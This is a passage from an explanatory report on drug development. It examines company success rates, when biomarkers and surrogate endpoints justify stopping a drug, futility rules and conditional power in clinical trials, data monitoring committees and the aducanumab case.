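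Luck is a weaker explanation for results that end up well above average. Lilly's 78% is much higher than the industry's usual rate in phase III. Estimates by Paul and colleagues imply that about 9% of drugs entering preclinical work get through phase III, and another set of industry figures in *Changing R&D models* implies about 5% over a similar stretch. A return to the industry average might therefore have taken AstraZeneca from 4% to between 5% and 9%, but not to 19%.

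However, none of the three companies stands out in the count by Schuhmacher and colleagues, who used public records instead of the companies' own reports.

| Company | Drugs in trials, 2006–2022 | First US approvals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 129 | 17 | 13.2% |
| Pfizer | 234 | 27 | 11.5% |
| Lilly | 108 | 12 | 11.1% |
| All 18 companies together | 2,092 | 274 | 13.1% |

(The 14.3% that Schuhmacher and colleagues report is the average of the 18 companies' rates, so a small company counts as much as a large one. Dividing all the approvals by all the drugs gives 13.1%.)

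The table is a poor test of whether the reforms worked, because it mixes the years before and after them. It also counts drugs still in trials in 2022 as failures and omits changes in a drug's use after its first approval. But it is a useful check on the size of the claims, because over 17 years the three companies best known for reforming their research were about average or slightly below it.

### Easier diseases

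A company can also improve its success rate by giving up on hard problems. In Chancellor's figures, 19.1% of programs for blood diseases go from phase I to approval, compared with 5.3% in neurology and 4.7% in cancer. A company with equal numbers of programs in blood diseases and neurology would expect an overall rate of 12.2%. If it closed its neurology department, the rate would rise to 19.1%, even if it tested drugs the same way. Pfizer's departure from neuroscience will have raised its success rate in this way, though by an unknown amount.

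In Vivo's *Why Products Fail in Phase III* identifies a new mechanism of action as the most important predictor of failure. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* links the industry's earlier decline to growing investment in high-risk areas, where patients had no good treatment and companies were trying unexploited biological mechanisms. A low success rate may therefore result from working on the diseases where a new drug would help most. Chancellor also warns that a company designed only for success would produce copies of existing drugs, though he credits AstraZeneca's strict criteria with its recent run of approvals.

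In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, IQVIA consultants Roland, Fox and Baker don't recommend the highest possible pass rate either. They call attrition "a necessary evil" and point out that success rates in different phases depend on one another. A manager with a phase II target could meet it by letting doubtful drugs through, leaving someone else to pay for the failures in phase III.

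### Did companies get more for their money?

Approvals and their value are better measures of success than pass rates, but they don't give a clear answer. AbbVie had the lowest success rate of the 18 companies, at 8.1%, and Amgen had the highest, at 22.8%. But AbbVie sells Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other immune diseases, which brought in nearly $200 billion over two decades. One drug like that can matter more than a large difference in success rates, so a gate that would have stopped Humira is a bad one even if it improves the average.

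Roland and Baker estimate that the median cost per approval at 14 large companies fell from $4.0 billion in 2012–16 to $3.1 billion in 2017–21. But they don't name the companies in this comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether those that reformed their early research saved more than the others. The figures also come from IQVIA's own model, which the firm uses in its consulting work.

Companies also stopped drugs that worked, and nobody has a good count of them. AstraZeneca shelved olaparib, its ovarian cancer drug, in the year the reform began. The drug's later revival depended on the framework's question about the right patient, so a good set of questions can help companies revive drugs as well as stop them.

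*Drug repurposing* found that companies may also lose faith in a drug when a rival's drug in the same class fails. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely it is that the rival's drug acted on its target. Suppose a target has a 25% chance of being the right one, and a drug that acts on the right target has a 60% chance of succeeding. If the rival's drug certainly acted on the target and still failed, the chance that the target is right falls to 12%. If there was only a 20% chance that the drug acted on it, the chance that the target is right falls to just 23%, and a company with a better drug should probably carry on. Pfizer's pillars help a company tell these cases apart.

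### How strong is the case?

The evidence that late-stage success improved is fairly good. Pfizer's phase II success rate and Lilly's phase III success rate rose more than a return to average would likely explain, and Pfizer's stayed high for several years. AstraZeneca's success rate also rose by a large amount, but the exact size of the rise is less certain because the later figure includes drugs that predate the reform. All these numbers come from the companies themselves, and the AstraZeneca employees who wrote its two reports owned shares in the company.

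There is moderate evidence that better candidates and better tests of mechanism caused part of the improvement. These changes can explain why more of Pfizer's drugs passed phase II even though it didn't stop more in phase I, and why AstraZeneca's success rate rose even though it is counted from nomination. But the companies also changed their mix of diseases, their management and the size of their portfolios at about the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much each change contributed.

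The evidence that killing drugs earlier improved results is weak. The arithmetic shows that killing them earlier can save money when the early test is accurate, and Lilly's phase III record is consistent with that. But the industry's sharp fall in phase I success was not followed by better results in phases II and III, and no company has published a controlled comparison. Without one, we can't tell how many good drugs the stricter gates have stopped. A company could, for example, randomly choose a few safe drugs that fail an early test and put them through phase II anyway.

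## When can a biomarker or surrogate endpoint justify stopping?

A company that wants to stop developing a weak drug early has to decide before it knows whether the drug helps patients, so it relies on a biomarker, such as a blood test or a brain scan. Some biomarkers are good enough to justify stopping a drug but not continuing it, and for others the reverse is true.

### From the dose to the patient

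Four links must hold for a drug to help anyone. The table illustrates them with a depression drug that blocks a receptor in the brain.

| Link | In the example | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Enough of the drug reaches the brain | This compound fails at this dose, and the idea is untested |
| Target engagement | The drug occupies most of the receptors | This compound fails at this dose, and the idea is untested |
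| Change in biology | Activity changes in the brain circuit that the receptor is thought to control | Blocking the receptor probably doesn't affect the circuit, or the scan is too insensitive |
| Patient benefit | The patient feels better | Changing the circuit probably doesn't help these patients |

If a drug can't reach its target at a safe dose, the company has a strong reason to drop the compound but no reason to drop the hypothesis.

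Engaging its target is weak evidence that a drug will help patients. Suppose half of all targets control the biology as researchers expect, and a fifth of those biological changes help patients. A drug known to engage its target would then have only a 10% chance of working.

### When can a marker replace the outcome?

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogate endpoints. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) mean the distribution of outcomes given the treatment. Statisticians usually break the standard down into four conditions:

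1. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The fourth condition, the most demanding, is that once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict their outcome.

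The next table uses invented numbers to show why the third condition isn't enough. Both drugs improve the marker in 70% of patients, but drug B also does harm by another route, which raises the risk of death by 15 percentage points for everyone who takes it.

| | Placebo | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose marker improves | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Death rate if the marker improves | 10% | 10% | 25% |
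| Death rate if it doesn't | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Overall death rate | 26% | 16% | 31% |

In every column, patients whose marker improves are 20 percentage points less likely to die. A researcher who looked only at this correlation would rate both drugs equally, although drug A saves lives and drug B kills people. Only drug A meets the fourth condition.

A marker can also accompany good health without causing it. People who exercise may have better cholesterol levels and healthier hearts, but a drug that improves cholesterol levels doesn't provide the other benefits of exercise. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the statistical model behind Prentice's four criteria leaves out such common causes, so even a marker that meets all four may mislead.

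The fourth condition is also hard to check. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, treats the condition as met if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the marker. But in a small trial, even a large remaining effect may not be significant, so a marker can pass because the trial had too few patients. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic.

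### Comparing effects across trials

Statisticians therefore moved from single trials to collections of them, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* recounts. For each past trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. They then fit a line:

βᵢ = a + bαᵢ + error.

If the trials lie close to the line, a new drug's effect on the surrogate is a good guide to its effect on the outcome. This test is better than checking whether patients with good markers do well, because it compares treatments' effects on the marker with their effects on patients. It would probably have revealed the problem with drug B if some of the past trials had tested similar drugs.

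Suppose past trials of cancer drugs suggest that each extra month before a tumour grows adds 0.4 months of life, and that the predicted total gain could be off by one month either way. If a new drug delays growth by two months, the predicted gain is 0.8 months of life, with a range from −0.2 to 1.8. This prediction doesn't establish that the drug prolongs life, but it is a good reason to stop if the company needs a gain of at least two months to justify phase III.

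In cancer, surrogate endpoints often correlate weakly with survival. Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*, collected 65 published estimates of how well a surrogate predicted survival across trials. The correlation was 0.7 or lower in 52% of them, so the effect on the surrogate explained less than half of the variation in the effect on survival. It was 0.85 or higher in only 23%.

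*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examines cancer drugs that the US regulator approved on early evidence, usually a surrogate endpoint. For 20 of the 46 approvals between 2013 and 2017, a confirmatory trial found longer survival or better quality of life. Some of the other drugs may also help patients, since not every trial had finished or measured survival well. Still, a company that treats a good surrogate result as proof of benefit will often be wrong.

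The method also needs many earlier trials of reasonably similar treatments. A drug with a new mechanism may not follow the relationship found in those trials, and companies most want an early answer about drugs of this kind.

### Better markers, more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic warning. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. CAST first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats were suppressed to stay on a drug or take a placebo.

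Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (8.3% against 3.5%). All of these patients had already met the surrogate endpoint, which was suppression of their extra heartbeats by a drug. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but the drugs that suppressed them could also cause fatal heart rhythms.

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart disease by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In a trial of 15,067 patients, the drug raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%. But 93 patients taking torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which may account for some of the harm. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) reports that Pfizer had spent $800 million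 when it stopped the drug in December 2006.

Other companies then had to decide whether torcetrapib had failed because of the compound or the idea behind it. Garzón-Vico and colleagues report that AstraZeneca ended its projects on the same target, while Merck and Roche carried on. Unlike torcetrapib, Merck's drug didn't raise blood pressure. In a trial of more than 30,000 patients, reported in 2017, it roughly doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by 9%, but Merck didn't seek approval. The deaths in torcetrapib's trial were therefore poor evidence that every drug on the target would be dangerous. But the small benefit from such a large rise in HDL suggests that raising HDL was never a good reason to expect a large benefit.

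### The fast-fail trial that passed

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) designed its "fast-fail" program around proof of mechanism. A drug had to change the relevant brain activity before anybody paid for large trials of its effect on symptoms. In *Fast-Fail Trial Shows New Approach to Identifying Brain Targets*, NIMH hoped the results would reduce the risks of developing psychiatric drugs.

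The first full test was of aticaprant, which blocks the kappa-opioid receptor. Animal studies suggested that blocking it might relieve *anhedonia*, a loss of interest and pleasure common in depression. In earlier scans, a 10-milligram dose occupied the receptor well. The researchers gave 45 patients the drug and 44 a placebo for eight weeks, then scanned them during a game in which quick responses could win money. The main measure was activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuit, while patients anticipated a reward.

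Aticaprant passed, with average activity of 0.72 on the drug and 0.33 on the placebo, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. Anhedonia scores were also slightly better on the drug, but overall depression scores were about the same.

But both groups had started at about 0.63, so most of the difference between them came from a fall in the placebo group rather than a large rise in the drug group. The researchers suggested, perhaps correctly, that the game becomes less exciting with repetition and that the drug prevented the decline. Changes in brain activity were also only weakly related to changes in anhedonia. The correlation was 0.2, so one accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

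The program's rule was to decide whether to continue based on the scan alone, because the trial was too small to measure symptoms reliably. The researchers acknowledged that they had no earlier example showing that the approach worked.

A phase II trial then encouraged the company further. In *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist* (2024), Schmidt, Kezic and colleagues added aticaprant or a placebo to patients' existing antidepressants. The main analysis left out people who had already improved on a placebo. In it, patients taking aticaprant improved by 2.1 points more on a 60-point depression scale, and the difference was 3.1 points when those people were included. The difference was larger in patients with more severe anhedonia, as the theory predicted. An ineffective drug would pass the trial's lenient threshold one time in five, though the results were stronger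 than the threshold required.

Johnson & Johnson moved on to VENTURA, a phase III program. pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out* reports that the program had five studies and that the company expected peak sales of $1 billion to $5 billion a year. *Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2025), in the EU Clinical Trials Register, shows that aticaprant beat the placebo by only 0.9 points in the first large trial. The second, also in the register, found a difference of 0.5 points. Chance could easily explain both results. Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended the program in March 2025 because of "insufficient efficacy" but said it would look for other uses for the drug.

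Neumora Therapeutics tested navacaprant, another drug that blocks the same receptor. Its first phase III trial, KOASTAL-1, failed (Psychiatric Times, 2025). *Navacaprant Fails Late-Stage MDD Trials* (HMP Global Learning Network) gives the results of two more. Neumora then dropped the drug in June 2026 (Neumora Therapeutics, 2026). The table shows the average improvement in each trial after six weeks, in points on the same depression scale.

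| Trial | Drug | Improvement with the drug | Improvement with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENTURA-1 | Aticaprant | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| VENTURA-2 | Aticaprant | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| KOASTAL-1 | Navacaprant | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| KOASTAL-2 | Navacaprant | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| KOASTAL-3 | Navacaprant | 10.1 | 10.8 |

Combining the two aticaprant trials gives a benefit of about 0.7 points, with a 95% range from a benefit of 2.4 to a harm of 1.0. A small benefit is still possible, but the 3.1-point benefit from phase II looks too high.

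In the two phase III VENTURA trials, patients taking aticaprant improved on a 68-point anhedonia scale by only 1.5 points more than the placebo group in one trial and 0.6 in the other. These results weaken one defence of the scan, which is that its makers wanted to treat anhedonia while phase III mainly measured depression.

The scan did make the failure more informative. Because aticaprant had reached its receptor and apparently affected the reward circuit, the phase III results count against the idea of treating depression by blocking that receptor, not just against one compound. But the scan didn't spare the company the expensive trials, which was the point of failing fast. One drug's results can't show whether the approach saves money on average, because that also depends on how many useless drugs such scans stop.

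### When the marker fails and the drug works

The opposite error is stopping a useful drug because of a marker. This nearly happened with interferon gamma. Researchers tested it in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited condition in which white blood cells can't make enough superoxide, a chemical that helps them kill bacteria. They hoped the drug would increase superoxide production.

In 1991 the International Chronic Granulomatous Disease Cooperative Study Group reported a trial of interferon gamma in 128 patients that measured both serious infections and superoxide production. Patients taking the drug had 20 serious infections, compared with 56 in the placebo group, but their superoxide production did not measurably improve. A company using superoxide production as its kill criterion would have dropped a drug that prevented most serious infections.

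Few such cases are known, as with other false kills. Researchers usually discover them only when a trial measures both the marker and the real outcome, or when the drug is already on sale for another use.

Ezogabine, an epilepsy drug, may be another example. *Emerging Medications for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that the drug improved anhedonia in a trial, but the increase in ventral striatal activity during reward anticipation was not statistically significant. Under the fast-fail rule, a drug with this result would not go forward, even if patients' symptoms improved. No large trial has tested whether ezogabine's benefit was real, so the drug may have been a false kill, or the improvement may have been due to chance in a small group.

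### Stopping and continuing need different markers

A drug's failure to change a marker is a good reason to stop if drugs rarely help patients without changing it, and a change in the marker is a good reason to continue if drugs that change it usually help. Principal stratification, one of the later approaches to surrogates, makes the first idea explicit. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* explains that this approach requires "causal necessity", meaning that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate.

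The two markers in the next table have opposite strengths. The pass rates are invented, and 10% of the drugs are useful at the start.

| | Target engagement | Dramatic tumour shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drugs that pass | 98% | 40% |
| Useless drugs that pass | 70% | 3% |
| Chance that a drug is useful after a pass | 13% | 60% |
| Chance that a drug is useful after a failure | 0.7% | 6% |

If the next trial is worth paying for with at least a 5% chance of success, the company should stop a drug that fails to engage its target but continue one that fails to shrink tumours dramatically. If a much larger trial is worth paying for only with at least a 30% chance, dramatic shrinkage would justify it but target engagement would not.

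Markers of target engagement are usually the best basis for stopping, because a drug can hardly work through a target it never reaches. The exception is a drug that works in some other way, as interferon gamma apparently did. Markers closer to the clinical outcome can be better reasons to continue, but the drug may still do harm that the marker doesn't measure, as happened in CAST and with torcetrapib. The aticaprant scan measured a step between target engagement and clinical outcome, and it may not have been accurate enough to justify stopping or continuing.

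A kill criterion also has to distinguish a marker that did not change from one that the trial measured too imprecisely to tell. Suppose a drug must raise brain activity by 0.2 to be worth pursuing, and a small trial estimates a rise of 0.15, with a range from −0.1 to 0.4. The result isn't statistically significant, but the true effect could be twice the required rise. If the trial had instead estimated no change, with a range from −0.1 to 0.1, the company could reasonably conclude that the drug had failed the test.

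## How do clinical trials stop for futility?

A large trial measures the outcome patients care about rather than a stand-in marker, but it can still end early. Partway through, statisticians conduct an *interim analysis*, comparing patients on the drug with those on the placebo. If the trial looks unlikely to show a benefit by the end, the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for it) can stop it for *futility*. Stopping saves money and spares later participants a treatment that probably doesn't work.

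Some trials are futile for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, call this *operational futility*. Their example is ACTIV-4B, a trial of blood thinners for outpatients with Covid-19. The researchers expected 4% to 8% of the control group to die or have a serious event such as a heart attack. After 558 patients had started treatment, only five people across all four groups had died or had such an event, so the trial was unlikely to show whether the treatments differed. It made sense to stop, but stopping was not evidence against the drugs.

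### Why the rule comes first

Early results fluctuate a lot. Suppose researchers look at a trial's results five times, at even intervals, and claim success whenever the result passes a threshold that a useless drug would pass 2.5% of the time at any single look. The useless drug then has about a 7% chance of passing at least once. Trials that can stop early for success therefore use stricter thresholds.

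Checking repeatedly for futility raises the chance of stopping a trial of a drug that works, because the results may look poor by chance at any one check. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from a council of drug regulators and companies, recommends that sponsors set the number and timing of interim analyses, and the rule for acting on them, before the trial begins.

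### One result, two answers

*Conditional power* is the chance that a trial will succeed, given the results so far and an assumption about the rest. Suppose a trial succeeds if its final test statistic, the drug's estimated benefit divided by the standard error, is at least 1.96, the usual one-sided 2.5% threshold. Suppose it also has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the drug works as well as the planners assumed. If the drug does work that well, the final statistic would average 3.24.

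Half way through, the statistic is 0.5. Let t be the fraction of the data collected, Z the statistic so far, and θ the average final statistic under the chosen assumption. The data so far contribute b = Z√t to the final statistic, which is 0.354 here. The remaining data add θ(1 − t) on average, with a variance of 1 − t, so

conditional power = Φ((b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

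- **If the planned effect holds for the rest of the trial,** θ is 3.24. The expected final statistic is 0.354 + 1.62 = 1.97, just above the threshold, and the chance of success is about 51%.
- **If the trend so far continues,** θ is b/t, or 0.707. The expected final statistic is also 0.707, and the chance of success is about 4%.

With a typical rule of stopping below 20%, the same data support continuing the trial under one assumption and stopping it under the other. Someone who chose the assumption after seeing the result could justify either decision.

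The next table, calculated from the formula, shows what each rule would do at a single halfway look.

| Assumption about the rest | Stop if the statistic is below | Useless drugs stopped | Drugs with the planned effect stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned effect | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% |
| Current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9% |

The trend rule stops far more trials of useless drugs, but it also stops about one in eleven trials of good ones, roughly half of which would have succeeded. More looks at the data make this worse. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that with six looks, including the final one, a trial designed for 90% power has only 69% if it follows the trend rule. They recommend using the planned effect for the main calculation.

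LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the cancer drug nintedanib, calculated conditional power from the trend in its data so far. With nearly half the data in, conditional power was 10%, and the trial stopped enrolling patients. Sixteen months after that analysis, the final results showed that the drug had significantly delayed tumour growth. Conditional power would have been 62% if the calculation had assumed the planned effect instead. The interim analysis had also relied on local doctors to judge whether tumours had grown, whereas the final one used central reviewers. When other researchers recalculated conditional power at several points in the trial, it fell below 20% only around the time of the decision to stop enrolment, and only with the local doctors' data.

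Planners tend to be optimistic about the effect a trial will find. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that observed effects are usually much smaller than the effects trials were designed to detect. A sponsor will therefore finish many hopeless trials if it keeps assuming the planned effect.

*Predictive power* is a compromise that averages conditional power over all the effects that still seem plausible, giving more weight to the likelier ones. In the example, it is about 10.5% for someone who had no opinion about the drug beforehand, and about 31% for someone who expected the planned effect, give or take 60%. The sponsor still has to choose an assumption in advance, but it is now about the opinion held before the trial rather than the size of the effect.

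### Spending the risk of a false kill

Another method starts from the share of good drugs that the sponsor is willing to lose. A trial with 85% power will miss 15% of drugs that have the planned effect. A *beta-spending function* (beta is the statisticians' name for this risk) sets how much of the 15% the trial may use up by each look. One common family is

risk used by time t = β(1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

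where β is the total risk and γ controls how early the trial uses it. By the halfway point a trial with γ = −4 has used 12% of its allowance, and one with γ = +2 has used 73%. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues work out the boundaries for a trial with four evenly spaced looks. It stops at a look if the test statistic is below the figure shown.

| Rule | First look | Second look | Third look | Patients needed (cautious = 100) |
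|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (γ = −4) | −1.06 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 100 |
| Moderate (γ = −2) | −0.60 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 104 |
| Aggressive (γ = +2) | 0.28 | 1.04 | 1.57 | 134 |

A statistic of 0.5 at the halfway point would stop the trial with the aggressive futility rule but not the one with the cautious rule. The aggressive rule can stop a trial at the first interim analysis even if the drug is slightly ahead, and it requires planning for a third more patients than the cautious rule to keep the same power. An aggressive rule might still suit an epidemic, when several treatments need testing, though Ortega‐Villa and colleagues note that opinions differ.

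A futility rule is *binding* if the trial must stop when its results cross the boundary, and *non-binding* if the sponsor may continue. A binding rule stops some useless drugs that would otherwise have passed by luck, so planners could lower the threshold for success slightly without raising the rate of false positives. But if the sponsor ignores the rule, too many useless drugs will pass. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against lowering the threshold because people often overrule these boundaries for good reasons, such as wanting more safety data. In its comments on the ICH draft, the MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge asked sponsors to check how a design would perform if they departed from its rules.

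### The people who see the results

These calculations normally go to an independent *data monitoring committee* and not to the team running the trial. The current US recommendations are in the Food and Drug Administration's 2024 draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*. Most members are doctors who know the disease and people who know how to run trials, and at least one is a biostatistician. A trial with unusually high risks may add an ethicist. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the members and can pay them for the work, but they should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable.

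The committee can discuss recruitment and dropouts with the sponsor in an open session. It then compares the treatment groups in a closed session, joined only by the statistician who prepared the analysis. Calling the groups A and B doesn't make the figures safe to share, since people can often guess which is which.

A doctor who learned that the drug was doing worse than the control might stop enrolling patients, and a sponsor might switch to an outcome on which the drug looked better. Withholding interim results from both prevents this. It also lets the sponsor change the trial in response to outside news, such as a rival's results, without suspicion that the interim results influenced the change. And it lets people with less reason to escalate their commitment to the trial judge bad results.

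The committee usually recommends that the trial continue. It can also recommend a change, a temporary halt or termination, but the sponsor makes the final decision. At a Stage-Gate meeting, the people who control the funding also see the evidence. In a trial, the committee sees the evidence, and the sponsor, which controls the funding, has to decide based on the committee's recommendation and as little data as possible.

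The researchers who know most about a treatment have often worked with its maker, and FDA warns against defining independence so strictly that it excludes them from a trial's data monitoring committee. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent, though FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

Both documents were still drafts in 2026. FDA's draft would replace guidance from 2006, but it wasn't final in August, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. ICH members endorsed their draft for consultation in June 2025, and the US version, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), was still marked "not for implementation" in May 2026. Swissmedic's account of ICH's June 2026 meeting, *Meeting of the International Council for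 Harmonisation*, lists a different guideline as newly final, and the next meeting is in November.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's aducanumab is the best-known drug to be revived after its trials were stopped for futility. It is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each comparing a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 18 months. The main outcome was a dementia score from 0 (best) to 18 (worst). In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials after a planned futility analysis.

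That analysis used pooled data from the two trials, as *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* recounts. Pooling is reasonable if the drug works equally well in both, but it can mislead if the results diverge. Suppose that two trials like the one in the worked example are half finished, one with a test statistic of 1.4 and the other with −1.0. On its own trend, the better trial has a 51% chance of success. If statisticians assume the average trend for both, its chance falls to 12%, and a 20% threshold would stop the pair. (These numbers are invented.)

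In October 2019 Biogen announced that a larger data set had given different results. In EMERGE, scores had worsened by 1.74 points on the placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. The 0.39-point difference was statistically significant but small on an 18-point scale. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* reports that in ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

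Biogen's researchers suggested that dosing explained the conflict. Protocol changes during the trials let more patients reach the full dose. Because the two trials enrolled at different rates, 29% of patients reached it in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE (*Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease*). That gap seems small for such different results. An exploratory analysis found a slower decline among some ENGAGE patients on high doses, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the disappointing main result.

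In November 2020 FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could be the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten of the eleven said no and the other was uncertain. FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, relying on the removal of amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, and required another trial to confirm a benefit. Three of the advisers resigned. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments.

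The March 2019 forecast was wrong about EMERGE, but it's much less clear that stopping was a false kill. A drug with no effect has about a 5% chance of passing at least one of two trials at the 2.5% threshold. A drug with the planned effect would finish behind the placebo less than 1% of the time in a trial with 90% power and a little over half of its data. The drug may have a small effect, or it may have none and EMERGE passed by chance.

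The early stop is one reason nobody can say, since only 1,812 of the 3,285 participants completed the trials (*Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*). Biogen also ended EVOLVE, a smaller study of how to manage the drug's side effects, in July 2019 because of the same futility analysis (*FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease*). One reversal doesn't show how often futility rules stop good drugs.

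### How often trials stop, and what they lose

Most trials have no futility rule. Walter and colleagues report that 38 of 894 trial protocols in an earlier study included a planned interim analysis for futility, and 21 of those 38 gave a statistical rule. Forty-six of the trials ended early for benefit or futility, 37 of them without a formal interim analysis or rule.

Futility stops are much more common in trials designed around interim analyses. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* covers 68 such trials, 28 of which stopped for futility. The trials that stopped early for any reason had typically collected 65% of their planned data.

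Walter and colleagues also examined 52 published trials that had stopped for futility, 30 of which had not defined a stopping rule in advance. Conditional power, which they could calculate for 25 trials, was below 15% in 23 of them if the trend continued. Under the planned effect, it was below 15% in only eight and above 50% in six. Many of these decisions therefore depended on an assumption about the treatment effect that the published reports usually didn't state.

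There is also a case for stopping trials more often. Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014), in *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, simulated one futility check in each of 33 British trials. With a threshold of 30%, the check could have stopped ten trials that continued and found no benefit.

Stopping a trial early means learning less about harms. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. If the trial stops after 500 people, the chance is 39%. The missing safety data matter less if the company abandons the drug, but they matter a lot if doctors already prescribe it or a related drug is in development. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues use CAST, the trial of heart-rhythm drugs, to argue that some trials should continue past the point of futility, because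 only strong evidence could persuade doctors that a popular treatment was harmful.

Stopping early also makes estimates for subgroups less precise. An estimate for a quarter of the patients is already half as precise as the estimate for all of them, and stopping the trial halfway makes it about 30% less precise still. Olaparib's revival depended on a subgroup like this.

Trials that stop for futility also tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, since poor results that occur by chance make stopping more likely. Walter and colleagues worry that the low estimate then discourages further testing. They reviewed three trials of ventilation methods for injured lungs, two of which had stopped for futility, and couldn't reach a firm conclusion about which method was better.

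### What the method needs

Conditional power is a forecast of one number, so everyone has to agree beforehand on which outcome to measure. LUME-Lung 2 had trouble even though its two analyses differed only in who judged the scans. The planners also need to know how much data the finished trial will contain, because otherwise they can't calculate t, the fraction of that data collected so far.

A futility analysis needs results that arrive steadily and early enough to act on. If a trial enrols patients evenly over 12 months and measures each one 18 months after they join, half of the results are in by month 24. By then every patient has been enrolled for at least a year, and the trial has only six months left. ICH warns that designs with interim decisions may be a poor choice when enrolment is this fast. Later patients must also resemble earlier ones and get the same treatment, a condition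 the aducanumab trials didn't meet after Biogen changed the dosing.

Slow enrolment can also make a trial futile. *Dose-enhanced versus standard TTFields for first recurrence of glioblastoma* describes a trial of electric-field therapy for brain tumours that enrolled 52 people between November 2020 and July 2023. The monitoring committee asked for an early look at the results in January 2024. Survival at 12 months was 6% higher with the enhanced treatment, but the difference could easily have been chance, and confirming it would have taken another 250 patients. The committee recommended stopping the trial, which would have needed nearly 13 more years to find those patients at its existing pace.

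## Do short review periods suppress breakthroughs?

Researchers may choose safer work if they know somebody will soon judge their results, whereas a drug works equally well whether or not statisticians check it halfway through a trial. The evidence suggests that people do take fewer risks when an early failure would cost them their pay or funding. There is much less evidence on how long a funder should wait before the first review.

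### Why the known method looks better at first

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and chooses a known method or a new one in each. At first, the known method is more likely to succeed. A researcher who tries the new method and succeeds learns that it is probably better and keeps using it, but goes back to the known method if the new one fails.

Suppose that each period lasts a year and the known method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of success each year, or useless, with none. Its chance of success in the first year is therefore 40%, and a single success raises this to 80%. A researcher who tries it first, and switches to the known method if it fails, can expect 0.4 successes in the first year and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 in the second. The total is 1.02, compared with 1.00 for someone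 who uses the known method in both years.

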